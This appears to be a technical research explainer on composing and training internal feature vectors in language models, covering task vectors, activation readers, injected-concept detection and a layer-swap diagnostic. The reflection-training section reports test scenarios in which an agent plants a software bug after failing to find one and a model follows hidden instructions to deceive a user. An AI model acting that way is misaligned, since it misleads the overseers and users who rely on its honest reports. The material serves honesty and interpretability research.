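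Experiments in Llama-7B tested this theory with tasks that mix two directions, such as changing "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Task vectors were 91% accurate at changing letters to upper case and 99% at changing them to lower case, but 55% on the mixture. The model scored 100% on the mixture when given ten examples in the prompt. With task vectors, it usually produced the right letter but in an arbitrary case. On a mixture of singular-to-plural and plural-to-singular, task vectors scored 51%, compared with 76% for examples in the prompt. They scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, which the theory predicts as exceptions.

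The explanation for these failures may be too specific. A language model doesn't represent antonyms as literal negatives of each other, since "hot" and "cold" are both about temperature. Perhaps the antonym task works because the model already has a reader for "opposite", and "switch the case" fails because it has no equally convenient one. Dong and colleagues also took their vectors from example prompts rather than training them. The trigger experiment shows that a trained vector can make behaviour depend on the input, so one might also succeed at switching case.

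Other evidence points to a limit on fixed vectors. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) tried to reproduce the change that examples make to a model's hidden state. One constant vector couldn't capture how that change varies with the question, so the correction had to depend on the input. A small network can supply the missing interaction by computing a different vector for each question, but then the small network is computing the interaction instead of the frozen model. Soft prompts also failed on the two-coin mixture, although the network could predict each coin separately.

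Coloured shapes provide a direct test of whether features interact, because a picture of a red square and a blue triangle has the same four features as one of a red triangle and a blue square. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) computed a vector for each of 36 coloured shapes and used these vectors to make models report, for example, a blue triangle in place of a red square, without changing what they reported about a third object. Vectors made by averaging activations succeeded in 78.1% of cases in Qwen and 75.3% in Gemma, while ordinary probe directions succeeded in 0–2%. The paper suggests that the models bind colour to shape by addition. However, a vector averaged over blue triangles would also contain any feature specific to that pairing, so a proper test would add a vector for "blue", taken from other shapes, to one for "triangle", taken from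 other colours.

### Signs that composition will suffice

The easiest check is to describe the concept in the prompt, or give examples, and require an immediate answer. If the model then behaves correctly, its existing readers can handle the concept in some form. That makes composition worth trying but doesn't guarantee that it will work, because the two-way tasks show that one vector may still fail.

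If the concept depends on two features together, the experimenter can prompt the model with neither feature, each one alone, and both, and check whether the answers differ as they should. A model that already treats "both" as a special case has some component that reads the two features together. If the concept needs only the separate effects of each feature, as with a short answer in German, the experimenter can probably add the vectors at suitable strengths.

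A sum of existing feature vectors that works without training on the combined task is better evidence than a trained vector, because nobody fitted it to the answers. A useful control is to replace one part of the sum with the vector for another operation, such as "capital" with "past tense", which should change the model's answers accordingly.

The important comparison for a trained vector is with LoRA trained on the same data, with both tested on new questions that apply the concept in ways the training didn't. If the two score about the same, composing existing features is enough. If LoRA does better, its added outputs may show why. If those outputs point the same way on every input, a constant vector should be able to match them, and the experimenter may only need a different layer or strength. If their direction changes with the input, and replacing them with their average removes the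 behaviour, the concept probably depends on an interaction that the frozen layers don't compute.

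## Training the network when existing readers are not enough

When LoRA succeeds on new questions and no single vector does, some of the network's weights have to change, but the comparison doesn't show which ones. Training could make earlier layers write the concept in a form that later layers already respond to, or make later layers respond to a new form. Ordinary fine-tuning can do both, in whatever mixture reduces the loss.

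### Changing the writers or the readers

A reader with weights w computes w·h from the stream vector h, so training can change the reading by changing h or w. Changing h affects every later reader, but only on inputs where the earlier layers' output has changed. Changing w affects only that reader, on every input whose stream vector has a component along the change in w.

Training the writers makes sense when a suitable reader already exists, but it won't help if the later layers can't use the concept. Swapping in recorded states can reveal a suitable reader, as it did for the bridge entities that LEGIBLE trains. To train the writers, the experimenter needs a target for the new state, or a training text that leads to one, and has to keep the states for other inputs from moving towards that target.

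Training the readers makes sense when no prompt or recorded state produces the behaviour, or when the states come from a source the experimenter can't change. Such training may partly explain why vision models do better when their language model is also trained on images. It usually takes more varied data, because the later layers have to learn each use of the concept, and it could damage their existing responses.

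The two terms depend on where one divides the network. Layer 15 reads what layer 10 wrote and writes what layer 20 reads.

### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, an indirect way to change what a model writes. The method trains a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it. The researchers argue that a model's unspoken reasoning uses the same word directions as its speech. If so, this training should also change the model's behaviour when nobody interrupts it.

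The researchers tested the method on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model began ten thousand tasks, and the researchers cut off each transcript at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then showed the same model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Anthropic's models should behave, and had it answer with a reflection on the task. Finally, they deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection. They computed the loss only on the reflection, so the model was not trained on demonstrations of honest behaviour in the task itself.

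The two tests contained no request to reflect. In one, the model had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one instead. In the other, it played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The directions for words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active with training, and the researchers also repeated the tests after removing these directions.

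| Model | Planted bug | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Original, directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training, directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Removing the directions reversed nearly all of the improvement on the planted bug. On hidden instructions, the trained model lost 0.18 of its 0.33 improvement, but this overstates the effect because the original model got worse too. The difference between the two models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25.

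The experiment shows that training changed what the model represents in its activations during a task, and that later layers use those representations. It doesn't show that the later layers stayed the same, because removing a representation would affect them whether they could already use it before training or learned to during training. A more direct check would be to add the same directions to the original model's activations and see whether its reports become more honest.

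### Untrained and trained readers of activations

Reader training is easier to isolate when the activations come from a frozen model and only the network that receives them can change. Patchscopes, the method that researchers used to look for bridge entities, and SelfIE (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) both leave the receiving model unchanged. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead fine-tunes the receiving model to answer questions about activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents this fine-tuning as a remedy for the main weakness of the untrained methods, which is that they give a model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

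Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. They put placeholder tokens in a prompt and, after the second layer, changed the state h at each placeholder to

h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is the recorded activation. The added vector is therefore always as long as the state it joins. They trained the receiving model with LoRA on about a million examples. Some asked about a hidden system prompt, some asked a yes/no question about a text, and most asked for the words just before or after the recorded activations. For Qwen3-8B, this took about 10 hours on one GPU.

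One test used facts that never appeared in the input. The researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, recorded activations on a sentence that gave only a person's name, and asked the reader for details such as the person's favourite food. In the open models, untrained readers answered correctly about 5% of the time and fully trained ones about 14%. In Claude Haiku 3.5, trained readers reached 35%.

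On yes/no questions about ordinary texts, the untrained readers were close to chance and the trained ones did much better. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained models were sensitive to the prompt's format rather than unable to read the activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) gives some support for this. When its researchers put activations from a scientific paper into a question about the paper's topic, untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered that the document was empty. A prompt that led the model to continue an abstract brought out some of the topic, although 100 of 500 outputs broke down into repetition. Part of the measured gap between trained and untrained readers may therefore be due to the prompt's wording. The researchers also wanted to compare against a trained reader but couldn't reproduce LatentQA from its released code.

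The 14% is also hard to judge because nobody knows how much a perfect reader would recover. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of questions about the invented people in the format they had trained on, but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. In a related dataset, linear probes on the activations reached 25%. Trained readers for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes/no questions than the models whose activations they received. A new reader may therefore use information that the model's own later layers don't use for the same question.

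A reader can also succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason trained readers are hard to evaluate. The biography test largely avoids the problem because the text contained only a name.

### Whether a model can report an injected concept

Researchers have also tested whether a model can report a concept injected into its activations. Naming the concept is weak evidence of further computation, because the injected vector can directly raise the score of the concept's word. But the vector has no such direct connection to "yes", so correctly answering "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?" requires a later component to respond to the injection.

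In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked several Claude models this question while injecting vectors for 50 words. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be longer to cause any detections, and then did so in 9 of 100 trials. After injections in later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without reporting an injection, as expected if mainly the direct route to the output remained.

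*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models detected many of the injections and gave no false positives, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B most often detected injections made in its middle layers. When the researchers supplied the "yes" and the model only had to name the concept, it did better with injections in later layers.

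Training greatly improves detection. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa used LoRA to train seven models to report concepts injected about two thirds of the way through the network. After training, Qwen2.5-32B detected injections of 121 new concepts 95.5% of the time, up from 7.9%, and named the concept 71.2% of the time. None of the seven models gave a false positive on clean inputs. For two models, they repeated the training and testing with injections at other depths.

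| Injection depth | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44%, but with 100% false positives | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

The high rates at 83% depth suggest that training can extend a reading window, since inserted tasks and entities had usually stopped working by that point in frozen models.

The trained readers respond to a particular family of directions rather than to any disturbance. Gemma correctly rejected 94% of random vectors of matched length. It detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression probes, which had a cosine of 0.86 with the difference-of-means vectors used in training, but only 1% of vectors from principal component analysis, which had a cosine of 0.29.

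### When the reader was already there

A model can have the reader even when its detection rate is low. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and removed the vector before asking about it. The model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. Adding a document to the prompt on how a model might access its earlier states raised that probability to 39.9%, while false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. Under the logit lens, the "yes" signal was strongest around layer 60 of 64 and faded in the last two or three layers. So the later layers had responded to the injection, and something just before the output suppressed the report.

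The prompt isn't a general remedy. The same document lowered accuracy in Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Training a single vector can have a similar effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* trained a constant vector that is added at layer 29 of Gemma3-27B whether or not a concept is injected. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 new concepts, with no false positives. Because the vector is constant, it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected, so the frozen layers must already have been computing that.

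Models that can detect injected concepts seem to have learned to do so after pretraining. When researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of training, the base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers couldn't distinguish injections from control trials. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers trained the fine-tuned version further, preference pairs produced the ability again, but the better answers alone did not. If an experimenter has to train readers, the contrast between right and wrong responses may therefore matter as much as the number of examples.

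### How new readers lose old features

Fonseca Rivera and Africa's training had serious side effects, although half of the examples were ordinary instructions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Steering vectors that push the model towards a wrong answer succeeded 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1%, so being able to report an injection didn't help it resist one.

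Masip and colleagues offer an account of forgetting that may apply here. In their framework, a network can lose a feature through its representation or through its readout. They measure how distinctly the network represents feature i by its allocated capacity,

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. For two perpendicular features of length one, each has a capacity of 1. If training rotates them until their cosine is 0.6, each capacity falls to 1/(1 + 0.36), or about 0.74, and later layers can't recover what was lost. But a feature can keep its full capacity and still go unread because the reader no longer lines up with it. Adjusting the reader can repair that.

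A small example shows how reader training causes this kind of misalignment. Suppose that a reader w = (1,0) responds to an old feature (1,0) with 1, and an experimenter trains it to give 1 for a new vector (−0.6, 0.8). At first it gives −0.6. Gradient descent on the new vector alone moves w along that vector, and it ends at

w = (1,0) + 1.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.04, 1.28).

The reader now outputs 1 for the new vector but only 0.04 for the old feature. This drop was avoidable, because the reader (1,2) outputs 1 for both. Training on old and new examples together would find that reader.

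In Masip and colleagues' toy model, training on a new task doesn't change old features if the new task doesn't use them and there is no weight decay. Training does the most damage when the old and new tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. Damage also becomes harder to avoid as the number of readers grows, because fewer directions are perpendicular to all of them.

Gemma's maths scores are not enough to determine which kind of loss occurred, but an experimenter can undo some of the damage without further training. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa multiplied all of LoRA's weight changes by 0.9, maths accuracy rose to 33.2% and detection stayed at 100%. Multiplying them by 0.5 raised maths accuracy to 78.1% but reduced detection to 43%.

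### Swapping layers to find where the gain comes from

The distinction between features and readouts suggests a way to tell which remedy a training run used, though this is a proposal and not an established test. The experimenter picks a layer k and builds two hybrid networks. One has the trained weights up to layer k and the original weights after it, and the other has the original weights up to layer k and the trained weights after it. If the training used LoRA, the experimenter can build each hybrid just by switching off the added matrices on one side of layer k.

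Write A(early, late) for a network's accuracy on new questions, with 1 for trained layers and 0 for original ones. The writers' contribution is A(1,0) − A(0,0), and the readers' is A(0,1) − A(0,0). What remains depends on having both:

A(1,1) − A(1,0) − A(0,1) + A(0,0).

As an illustration, suppose that training raised accuracy from 10% to 70%.

| Trained early, original late | Original early, trained late | Interpretation |
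|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | The early layers now write something that the original readers can use |
| 12% | 65% | The late layers learned to read what the early layers already wrote |
| 12% | 12% | The two halves changed together and each needs the other |
| 65% | 65% | Either change is enough |

The result depends on k, so the experimenter should ideally try every layer. As k goes from 0 to the last layer, the network with trained early layers changes from the original model to the fully trained one, and a steep rise in the result along the way shows which layers matter. If a hybrid performs badly, its halves may be incompatible, so the experimenter should also measure both hybrids on ordinary text. When the concept enters as an injected vector, k has to be above the injection layer, or the early half never processes the vector.

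For reflection training, high accuracy after swapping the original late layers back in would show that the model's existing readers were enough. Fonseca Rivera and Africa provide the closest existing evidence for injected concepts. In both the original and the trained Gemma 2 9B, a linear map plus a constant predicted how an injected vector would change the last layer, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.83. But the change predicted for the original model didn't trigger a detection in the trained one. They conclude that training redirected a transformation the model already had. Because this redirection takes place over many layers, the swap would probably give a mixed result.

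### An order of attempts

Before starting, the experimenter should set the minimum accuracy required on new questions that use the concept in a further step, and the largest acceptable drop in performance on other tasks. Each attempt below changes more of the network than the one before. If recorded states do not produce the behaviour at any layer or position, training the earlier layers alone is unlikely to help, and the experimenter can skip the fourth attempt.

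| Attempt | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the concept in the prompt, in several wordings and with examples | The required accuracy is reached and a prompt is acceptable | No wording is good enough, or the concept has to work without a prompt |
| 2. Insert vectors and recorded states into the frozen model | One setting reaches the required accuracy and clearly beats random vectors | A search over layers, positions and lengths finds no such setting |
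| 3. Train one vector, then a soft prompt | The required accuracy is reached | More vectors and more data no longer improve results on new questions |
| 4. Train the earlier layers and freeze the later ones | The required accuracy is reached with other tasks intact | The new state matches its target, but the answers are still wrong |
| 5. Train the later layers with a small LoRA, mixing in old tasks | The required accuracy is reached; then lower LoRA's strength as far as it allows | Accuracy levels off too low while other tasks are still intact |
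| 6. Train all layers, then run the layer swap | One trained half is enough, so the other can return to its original weights | Nothing cheaper remains; give up if the loss on other tasks passes the limit |
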